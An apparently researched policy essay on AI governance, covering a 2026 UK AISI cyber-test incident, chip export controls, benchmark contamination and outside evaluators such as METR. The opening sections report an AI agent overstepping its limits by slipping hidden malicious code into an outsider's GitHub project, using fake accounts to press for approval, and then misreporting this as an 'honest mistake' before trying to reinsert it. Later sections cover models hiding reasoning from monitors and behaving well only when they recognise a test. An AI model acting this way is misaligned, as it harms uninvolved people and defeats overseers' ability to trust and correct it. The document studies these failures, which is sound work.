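A test that went wrong in July 2026 had elements of both kinds of problem. UK AISI was measuring how well AI agents could break into simulated computer networks to retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to its *Incident Report*, UK AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that such actions occurred in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs.

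XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the worst run. After permitted methods failed, Mythos 5 concluded that its target got software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and chose a project whose developer had nothing to do with the test. It submitted a change containing hidden malicious code and used fake accounts to press for approval. When an outsider warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 called this an "honest mistake", appeared to correct it, and then tried to put the code back. Nobody approved the change, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

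UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents had not broken out of anything. Some instructions also mistakenly put the intended solution off-limits. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 attacked the forbidden route in 7 of its 10 runs with such instructions. Agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions, so the mistake can't explain all of the misbehavior.

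UK AISI ran the test in a way that exposed outsiders to a danger it knew how to limit. By its own account, it already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It also had no live monitoring designed for these runs. The misconduct began on July 25, and the security team noticed it on July 28, when a general alarm flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team contained the incident within about an hour of noticing it.

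This was an ordinary governance failure inside a single organization. A remedy existed, but internet access was the default in these tests, and the strangers whom a mistake might harm had no say. There may also have been a rebound effect, in which alignment training led to fewer precautions. UK AISI had not told the agents to avoid manipulating people because it had not been clear that models with such training needed the instruction.

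*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) simulated the moment before the attack. The researchers edited the summary that Mythos 5 used to keep track of its long task, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the developer was a real person outside the test. With about four of them, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that an attack was harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16. Adding a section telling it not to attack reduced this to 3 samples out of 25. A plain instruction might therefore have prevented most of the trouble in July, though a simulation can't prove that.

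Järviniemi and colleagues describe Mythos 5's thinking as a form of "motivated reasoning". Its arguments that the developer was simulated often relied on weak evidence, such as a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also keep. Every clearly invalid argument they found favored going ahead. They suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they lacked the information about training needed to confirm it.

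They also ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios and recorded how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 may have scored zero for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles when it stopped, so it might attack if the attack were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack was out of scope or harmful. But the newer Claude models suspected that they were in an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, whereas UK AISI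 can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognized the test. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is also uncertain, because in 89% of its runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

| Test | How UK AISI ran the evaluation | How the model behaved |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Probably yes; UK AISI tightened its controls after the incident | Probably yes; Anthropic had nothing to gain from the attack |
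| Idle remedy | Yes: network controls and live monitoring | Only in part: an instruction stopped most simulated attacks, but not all |
| Rebound | Some sign of it, in the missing instruction | Unknown |
| Compliance | Yes: restrict the network and watch the runs | No: a clean record may reflect awareness of the test |

UK AISI could reduce the danger before anyone had explained the model's behaviour. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter internet controls, live monitoring and redesigned tests, after which most evaluations could resume by October.

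Containment is harder outside a laboratory because a company that wants an agent to answer email and change code on live systems can't cut it off from the internet. Released models normally keep the filters that UK AISI had turned off, which helps, but their users still depend more on the model's own restraint. The technical gap therefore matters more in everyday use than it did in this test.

### Rules that need a meter

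Some problems fit neither label because preventing them takes both a rule and a tool. Anthropic reports that in four earlier incidents, an outside company that builds tests for it told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A rule requiring a manager to approve internet access might have changed UK AISI's decision, but it would not have prevented these incidents, because nobody had decided to connect the model. An automatic check for live connections could have caught the error, but someone would still have needed to be responsible for stopping the run.

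Better detection reduces the fine needed to deter violations. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company saves $50,000 by breaking a rule on how it contains its AI agents. If inspectors catch one violation in 50, the fine must exceed $2.5 million to make cheating unprofitable on average. If an automatic log catches nine in ten, about $56,000 is enough. Far more officials would impose the second fine than the first. The lack of a reliable log is a technical gap until someone invents one. After that, if companies won't install it or officials ignore what it records, the problem is a governance failure.

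A model's written reasoning, the notes it produces while working on a task, is the closest thing to a measure of its intentions. Järviniemi and colleagues call access to this reasoning crucial to understanding the incident. But the reasoning is an unreliable guide. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's invalid arguments made its actions look acceptable.

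Penalties can make monitoring a model's reasoning even less reliable. Großmann cites research showing that if developers train a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning, the model may learn to hide its misbehavior. A developer could cause this unintentionally while trying to fix a problem. A regulator that fined companies for every suspicious passage would give them a reason to train such passages away. It might do better to forbid training against the monitor, though it would then need a way to check how developers train their models.

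## Which risks of shared computing power come from its rules?

Compute is much easier to measure than a model's goals. The chips are expensive, only a few companies make them, and a data center can log every hour they run. Yet for four years the United States barred Chinese companies from buying its most advanced AI chips while leaving them free to rent the same chips in other countries. This gap came from how officials interpreted the law, and a better chip would not have closed it. Rules also determine who gets time on a public supercomputer and which developers have to report a large training run.

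### When chips become a commons

A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. It is subtractable, because a chip busy with one job can't give its full speed to another. It is also easy to withhold, since the owner can close a customer's account. That makes it a private good, like a loaf of bread. It becomes a common-pool resource only when someone pools it and promises access to a whole group.

A thousand chips provide 8.76 million chip-hours a year, however heavily people used them the year before, so a pool of chips doesn't run down as an aquifer does. But nobody can save an idle hour, whereas a Kansas farmer with a five-year water budget can leave water underground for a drought. The main problem is therefore crowding, and a good rule has to pass unused time to someone else quickly.

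When teams need more computing power than is available, the rule for dividing it can give them a reason to exaggerate their needs. Suppose ten teams share 1,000 chip-hours, each needs 120, and the manager cuts every request by the same proportion. If all ten are honest, each gets 100. If one team asks for 240 instead, it gets 182, more than it can use, and the other nine drop to 91. If all ten ask for 240, each gets 100 again, but the manager no longer knows how much each team needs. Adding chips would help, unless the teams' requests grew too.

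### Who gets time on public machines

Public pools deal with this by reviewing applications. Garrido-Merchán gives two examples, the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) and the European supercomputing program EuroHPC. NAIRR began as a pilot in January 2024. Researchers and teachers based in the United States can apply, and the National Science Foundation and its partner agencies choose among the proposals. EuroHPC is open to researchers, companies and public bodies in participating countries. It allocates the EU's share of time on each machine, and experts review the larger scientific projects. The host countries allocate the rest of the time.

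The share of computing time that goes to safety research depends largely on the topics each call for proposals covers. NAIRR's first call was for work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and in May 2024 the National Science Foundation announced 35 projects that would get time. Later calls covered AI research much more broadly. No standard figure exists for safety's share, partly because people disagree about what counts as safety research. A project that protects the privacy of medical records is work on trustworthy AI, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether a model would attack a stranger's computer. Counting projects can also mislead, because one large training run may use more chip-hours than a hundred small studies.

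Europe's next pool will be much larger. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said in November 2026 that Europe plans seven very large AI computing centers, called "gigafactories", for about €30 billion, according to the news agency Xinhua. The plan relies on private investors, who will want to sell time to paying customers. Researchers' access will therefore depend on how much time governments reserve before they commit their money. After that, governments could lose their bargaining power, much as tail-end farmers in Nepal lost theirs once the permanent headworks were in place.

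### Renting what one may not buy

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls, concluded in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its rules. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The first US controls on advanced AI chips came eight years later.

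BIS did close a related gap. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A Chinese developer's subsidiary in Malaysia could not buy the chips unless the exporter had a license, but it could rent them from a nearby data center.

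The US government wanted to limit what Chinese developers could train, which depends on chip-hours, but its rules restricted the chips themselves. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Chinese companies turned to data centers in Southeast Asia that could legally own the chips. The companies came to depend on this access. Unnamed sources told The Business Times in November 2026 that Moonshot, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely. The Mojave water market had a similar flaw. Its boundary followed old survey lines in places, and landowners just outside it drilled more wells.

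A new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule aims to bring protections for remote access closer to those for physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a license if they know that their chips will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data center takes on such customers after buying the chips. Data centers that were already serving them have 90 days to get a license.

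"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 of them. Because the limit is on total performance rather than the number of chips, faster chips don't loosen it.

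The rule also requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where US officials see a high risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters are exempt from this second requirement if suppliers file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). But an American cloud company in Malaysia that rents a large block of chips to a Chinese developer would still be subject to the first requirement.

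### Who objects, and what may escape

Supporters of the rule include John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he welcomed the rule as a way to close gaps that China had exploited for years. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier rentals "contestable", which matters to companies that had relied on the 2009 opinion. The firm also expects the threshold and the method of adding up computing power to be key issues in the public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027.

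Much of the cost falls on countries that had no formal role in writing the rule. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). A property consultant told Mustaffa that projects with many Chinese customers could now struggle to get funding, and a former project manager thought that up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia might never be built. Governments in the region have been cautious in public. Malaysia's trade minister told data centers to comply, though The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports that some in the country want better guidance. Singapore is discussing the details with US officials, according to Ang's *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (2026).

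Ostrom found that long-lasting commons usually gave the people under a rule some say in changing it. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) explains that the US government skipped the usual notice and comment before the chip rule took effect. A government that fears a rush to stockpile chips has some reason to act without warning. But the rule depends on foreign data centers checking who their customers are, and they have more opportunity to neglect those checks than a farmer has to break a water rule when neighbors can read the meter.

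A determined customer could still look for ways around the rule:

| Feature of the rule | Possible way around it |
|---|---|
| It adds up computing power across linked data centers | Rent smaller amounts at several sites with no links between them |
| It exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media | Pass off other training as work on a recommendation system |
| It applies when the supplier knows who the customers will be | Rent through a company that hides its real owner |
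| It covers companies by headquarters and ultimate parent | Move the headquarters abroad and cut the formal tie to a Chinese parent |

US export law treats deliberately ignoring warning signs as a form of knowledge, which narrows the third route. The exemption for recommendation systems may be harder to police because the same chips can train a shopping recommender or a language model, and a data center operator may know how many hours a customer has used without knowing what the customer was training.

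### Meters for chips

Location checks could help with a different problem, chip smuggling. Some US senators want the Commerce Department to track AI chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). In one method, a server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key in its hardware, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. If the server were in Singapore, that would show that the chip was not in mainland China. Networks add delays, so a slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is far away, and the check fails if someone extracts the key.

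The response from a chip in the Malaysian state of Johor doesn't show whether the person renting it works for a local bank or a Chinese AI developer. Measuring the use of rented chips means identifying customers, which depends on reports. According to ABC News, the new rule requires overseas data centers to identify their end users if they serve companies in countries such as China, Russia and Iran. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register already required some license applicants to list remote users with ties to China and seven other places, and to show that they screen their customers.

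Reporting requirements are only useful if failing to report has consequences. In Sheridan 6, the state assumes that an irrigator who doesn't report has pumped the yearly maximum. Similarly, a chip rule could treat any chip that stopped responding to location checks as diverted until its owner explained why. Honest owners would sometimes have to explain a broken cable, but owners could no longer hide a chip without consequences.

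Someone still has to act on the meter readings, and the Megaspeed case suggests that this can take years. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, rents out computing power to Chinese customers, and US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to a joint statement reported by ABC News, the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024. By June 2025, Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list and US agents had visited the company with Singapore police. The US government did not add Megaspeed and six related entities to its trade blacklist until November 24, 2026.

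Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. The Justice Department was running a criminal investigation, which can be a good reason to wait, but President Trump suggested that Commerce may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, officials had the information and hesitated for political reasons, as the officials in charge of wells often did. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, considers robust enforcement and deal-making with China as possible futures for the export controls, and rates a middle path as more likely than either.

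### Thresholds that go stale

Export controls limit who may use chips. Other rules use compute to decide which developers have extra duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must test such a model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. These thresholds are attractive because developers can estimate their compute before training begins, but cannot test a model's abilities until some version of it exists.

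The drawback is that the same level of AI ability keeps getting cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, the research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In one of the more extreme cases, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

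These figures measure the cost of using a model, while the legal thresholds count the operations used to train it. Part of the fall in cost may come from cheaper chips or lower prices, which don't change the number of operations. The compute needed to train a model with a given ability may therefore be falling more slowly than 13-fold a year. The table compares the 13-fold rate with a slower one, for a dangerous ability that first appears in a model trained with ten times the threshold.

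| Years later | Compute needed if it falls 3-fold a year | Compute needed if it falls 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times the threshold | 10 times the threshold |
| 1 | 3.3 times | 0.8 times |
| 2 | 1.1 times | 0.06 times |
| 3 | 0.4 times | 0.005 times |

If the compute an ability needs starts at *m* times the threshold and falls *k*-fold a year, it drops below the threshold after log *m* / log *k* years. Here that is about 11 months at the faster rate and 25 months at the slower one. If a law with this threshold took two years to pass, it would take effect more than a year too late at the faster rate, and only about a month before it went out of date at the slower one.

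A threshold lowered at the same pace would soon cover a great many developers whose models are nowhere near the most capable. At 13-fold a year, a limit of 10²⁶ would fall to about 6 × 10²³ in two years, only twice what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. A fixed threshold also covers more developers over time as they spend more on training, so it can be too strict and too loose at the same time.

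The new chip rule has a similar weakness. A developer that rented 760 H100s for a year and ran them at 40% of their top speed could carry out about 10²⁵ operations, enough to reach the EU's threshold. As training methods improve, the same chips will produce better models, but their score under the rule won't change.

Both laws allow some adjustment. The European Commission can change its threshold and designate models that fall below it. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state law's definitions. A threshold makes more sense as a first filter that officials revise often than as a fixed line between safe and dangerous models.

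### Data centers above an aquifer

The studies of wells apply directly to data centers that cool their chips with groundwater. South Dakota Legislative Research Council's *Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) describes the water and electricity use of very large centers as a concern for nearby communities, and gives 100 megawatts as a common definition of "very large". If such a center evaporated one liter of water for every kilowatt-hour, it would use about 710 acre-feet a year, as much as five or six average Kansas wells, and none of that water would soak back into the ground. Under the rule of capture in Texas, its neighbors would have little protection. Dry cooling could remove most of this demand, though it usually uses more electricity. But without a cap on the whole aquifer, other users could pump the water that the data center saved. A cap with tradable shares, as in the Mojave, would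 make a new data center buy its water from someone who agreed to pump less. Data centers are also easier to inspect than farms, since one inspector could check a single large user more often than Guanajuato's inspectors can check 20,000 wells.

### What better technology would remove

Technology could help most with the outdated threshold. Regulators count operations because they have no reliable way to measure how dangerous a model is. With a trustworthy test, they could base duties on the result and use compute only to decide which models to test first. Technology could also make the exemption for recommendation systems enforceable, if it could verify what kind of model a customer is training without exposing the customer's data.

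Location checks would make smuggling harder to hide, but officials would still have to be willing to act. Closing the gap for rented chips required a change in the law, because even a perfect record of who rented which chips would have shown mostly legal transactions. More chips would shorten the queues for public supercomputers, but someone would still have to decide how much computing time should go to safety research.

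## Why do shared AI tests lose their value?

A shared test of AI models loses value when developers train on its questions, or try many versions of a model and report only the best score. Either practice can inflate a model's score, which makes the test less informative for everyone who relies on it. Keeping questions secret and setting stricter reporting rules can slow the loss. Outside evaluators can examine a model more closely than a public test can, but they see only what companies show them, and they lack settled methods for measuring the most serious risks.

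### How developers use up a test

A benchmark needs upkeep, like the shared datasets that Garrido-Merchán describes. Unlike most data, a benchmark's questions also lose their value once models have been trained on the answers.

Contamination happens when test questions leak into training data. Suppose model A can solve 60% of unfamiliar problems and model B can solve 70%, but A's training data contained the answers to 30% of the test. If A gets all of those right and 60% of the rest, it scores 72% (30 + 0.6 × 70). The published scores then put A ahead of B, with no sign that B is better at unfamiliar problems.

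Shared AI tests can lose their value even if nobody cheats. Developers train models on much of the public internet, where people post and discuss test questions. A developer that searches its data for these questions and removes them does all the work and may score lower, but all its rivals share the benefit of a test that people can trust. Leaks also last, because next year's models may learn from the same web pages.

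Developers can make a test less useful without training models on it. If they keep whichever version of a model scores best, after many rounds they will have favored versions that suit the test's quirks.

### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

From 2024 to early 2026, developers widely used a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified to show how well their models could program. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how it worked. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, used real bug reports from 12 open-source projects, each paired with a human programmer's fix. A model received the report and the unfixed code, and had to write its own fix. Hidden checks then showed whether the bug was gone and whether everything else still worked. Some of the problems were unfair, so OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500.

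The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test, OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems turned out to have serious flaws. The most common flaw was that the checks required details the bug report never mentioned. For example, one set of checks required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

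That comes to about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the others but none of these would score about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time. Even without any leaks, the test could measure little further progress.

There were also leaks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the model's written reasoning included a parameter from a later release of the software. The hidden checks required that parameter, but the bug report did not spell it out. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every problem, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details for at least some of the problems. Google's model once did so when given only the problem's ID.

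GPT-5 had access to the answers, so it could have given them away. OpenAI used another model to check for this and reviewed the strongest cases by hand. The exercise is good evidence that all three companies' models had seen some of the problems, but it does not measure how many points this added to any model's score. OpenAI had an interest in how people ranked its rivals, but it found the first signs of contamination in its own models and stopped reporting its scores on the test. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

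### The replacements

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test built by Scale AI. On its 731 public tasks, the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI also audited this test. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that reviewers working with AI agents judged 200 tasks to be broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

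Models can still pass some broken tasks. With 30% of the tasks broken, the model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some tasks had such lax checks that an incomplete fix could pass. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered what the checks required. OpenAI had found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, but less than in the older benchmark, and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory.

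OpenAI now wants experienced programmers to write new tests from scratch. That is expensive, and the companies most willing to pay for it often sell AI products. Cognition, which sells an AI coding agent, launched a test called FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. It grades a model's changes on whether a project's maintainers would accept them, which is closer to what users care about than passing a fixed set of checks. In November, Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on the test, the best result in its own comparison. Scale AI sells training data to the developers whose models it tests, and Meta bought nearly half of the company in 2025. These ties don't show that anyone has rigged a test, but they give outsiders a reason to want to check.

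### Ten tries at a leaderboard

*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) explains that Chatbot Arena users type their own question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores much like chess ratings. Since users keep asking new questions, there are no fixed questions or answer key to leak, but developers can still tune their models to the style and topics that voters like.

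They could also choose which results to publish. Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let a few developers test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries, and Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a smaller developer that competes on the same leaderboard.

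Publishing only the best of several scores exaggerates performance, even if the versions tested are equally good. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions and publishes the highest score. If each score has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of the ten will average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or about 15 points too high.

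| Equal versions tested | Average excess in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 100 | 25 points |

A 15-point lead means winning only about 52% of the votes against the other model. That is a tiny difference in quality, but it can decide the order when the top models are close together. Picking the best of several versions can also inflate scores on fixed tests. For a model that solves 80% of problems like those in a 500-problem test, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, so the best of ten equally good versions could score nearly 3 points too high. That is about half of the progress on SWE-bench Verified in its last six months.

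In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Random error would have to be about 65 points, not 10, to explain that gain, unless the versions differed in quality. If they did differ, choosing the best is ordinary product development rather than a distortion, provided the developer releases the version it tested. The researchers' experiment on the real leaderboard is better evidence of distortion. They submitted several private versions and found that this could raise a developer's ranking even when the versions were identical.

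The operator, then known as LMArena, replied that it had published information about pre-release testing since March 2024 and that any developer was free to submit more models. It also saw no sense in showing scores for models that the public could not use. The offer to submit more models helps developers with the resources to build many versions, but it doesn't make the published scores more accurate. Scores for unreleased models would still be useful, because readers could use the number of attempts to judge how far to discount the best score. Alternatively, the operator could discard the votes that a developer used to choose a version and score that version only on later votes, which would remove the part of the excess that comes from luck.

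### Secret questions and published results

Some remedies change the test, and others change who controls it or what people must report.

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the questions | Keeps them out of training data | Outsiders can't find the faulty ones |
| Write fresh questions | Gets ahead of old leaks | Costs more, and makes scores from different dates hard to compare |
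| Look for leaks | Shows which scores to distrust | A model may have learned from an answer it can't recite |
| Give the hidden questions to an independent body | Removes the temptation to favor one's own products | Someone has to pay that body and check its work |
| Limit submissions | Reduces the gain from picking the best of many | Developers can rehearse on similar tests of their own |
| Require developers to publish every result | Lets readers allow for the number of tries | Nobody can easily tell whether a developer left some out |

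Keeping a test secret makes its flaws harder to find. OpenAI's engineers could find the flaws in both coding benchmarks because they could read the problems, the checks and the original fixes. If a hidden test has the same flaws, outsiders will see only the scores. The developer may also be able to get the hidden questions. If a tester sends them to a model that runs on the developer's servers, the developer could keep a copy, and the tester has only a promise or a contract to prevent that.

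Keeping test questions out of training data takes cooperation as well as software. A test's author can add a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers find the test in their data and filter it out. This works only if people who repost the questions keep the marker and developers check for it.

Limits on submissions are easier to enforce, because a leaderboard's operator knows who has submitted what. In the example above, cutting the versions from ten to two would reduce the excess from 15 points to 6. But few people would visit a leaderboard that lacked the best-known models, so the operator has a reason to be lenient with their developers.

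Selective publication is mainly a governance failure, because the remedy is known and costs little. Bad scoring is harder to classify. Three experts approved each problem in SWE-bench Verified, yet at least 16% of the problems were flawed. More money for review would help, but even with ample funding it is difficult to design a set of checks that accepts every correct fix and rejects every wrong one.

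### What METR concluded about Anthropic

A coding score is little help in judging whether a model might work against its users. Companies increasingly bring in outside evaluators to study such questions. One of the best known is METR, a nonprofit that assesses the most advanced AI models.

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks from its own models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about one of these reports, the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR assessed that rating in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause it,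 and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk.

This is weak reassurance, since models keep getting more capable. A "low" result is also little evidence that the risk is low rather than moderate if the test would probably have returned "low" in either case.

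Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. METR saw them in the internal version, and they led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues had limited access themselves, since they based their review entirely on the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither and asked only for minor changes. Still, a company with this right can mislead the public by publishing only favorable reviews, just as it can by testing privately on a leaderboard and publishing only its best score. Suppose each reviewer has a 50% chance of approving a dangerous system. A company that commissions three independent reviews, and can suppress any of them, has an 88% chance of getting at least one favorable review to publish.

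### Seeing more without knowing more

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, and that Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

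METR published two documents based on deeper access in November, about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind these findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. The redactions also protect Anthropic from competitors, but the safety argument is reasonable if faster progress is dangerous. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic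 Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on an unredacted report and judged the redactions justified on balance. Under its newer terms, METR may at least disclose that redactions took place and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material. This would make it harder for a company to hide bad news unnoticed.

Even if every redaction were lifted, the evidence would still be hard to interpret. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together.

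Capability tests are losing their value for reasons similar to those affecting public benchmarks, even though developers can't train on tests that are kept secret. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of what the model could do. It had to rely partly on trends and on information from Anthropic to conclude that the model probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks. Harder tasks would help, but not for long at the current pace of progress. That same month, METR told its supporters that AI agents could already complete some programming tasks that would take people weeks.

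A model may behave well on a test of its intentions because it recognizes the test, a problem that UK AISI ran into. In March 2026, this was METR's main disagreement with Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists it among the limitations of the August assessment. Even an evaluator who worked inside the company and could read every document would face the same problem.

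Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to speak of "verifying" companies' claims about loss of control, because the claims are too vague to confirm or refute and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Cotra, who works at METR, wants evaluators to investigate like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Companies could then copy one another's precautions, and outside scientists, who stand to lose from a disaster but gain less from faster progress, could question the conclusions. These scientists could also judge whether the evaluators had done a good job, though Anthropic's redactions in November removed much of the information they would need to do so.

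### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in a company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR relies on donations and has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free access to their models. The British government funds UK AISI, which ran the July cyber test. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm. Accenture has had a business partnership with Anthropic since 2025, so it has more reason to please the company.

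An evaluator that refuses a company's money can still depend on it in other ways. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. Anthropic can also end METR's access whenever it likes. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but banks can't send those supervisors away.

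METR's record is some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and the October review was also unflattering. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. METR can publish criticism, but it can't make Anthropic delay a release or fix its monitoring, and a company that disliked the criticism could invite someone else next time.

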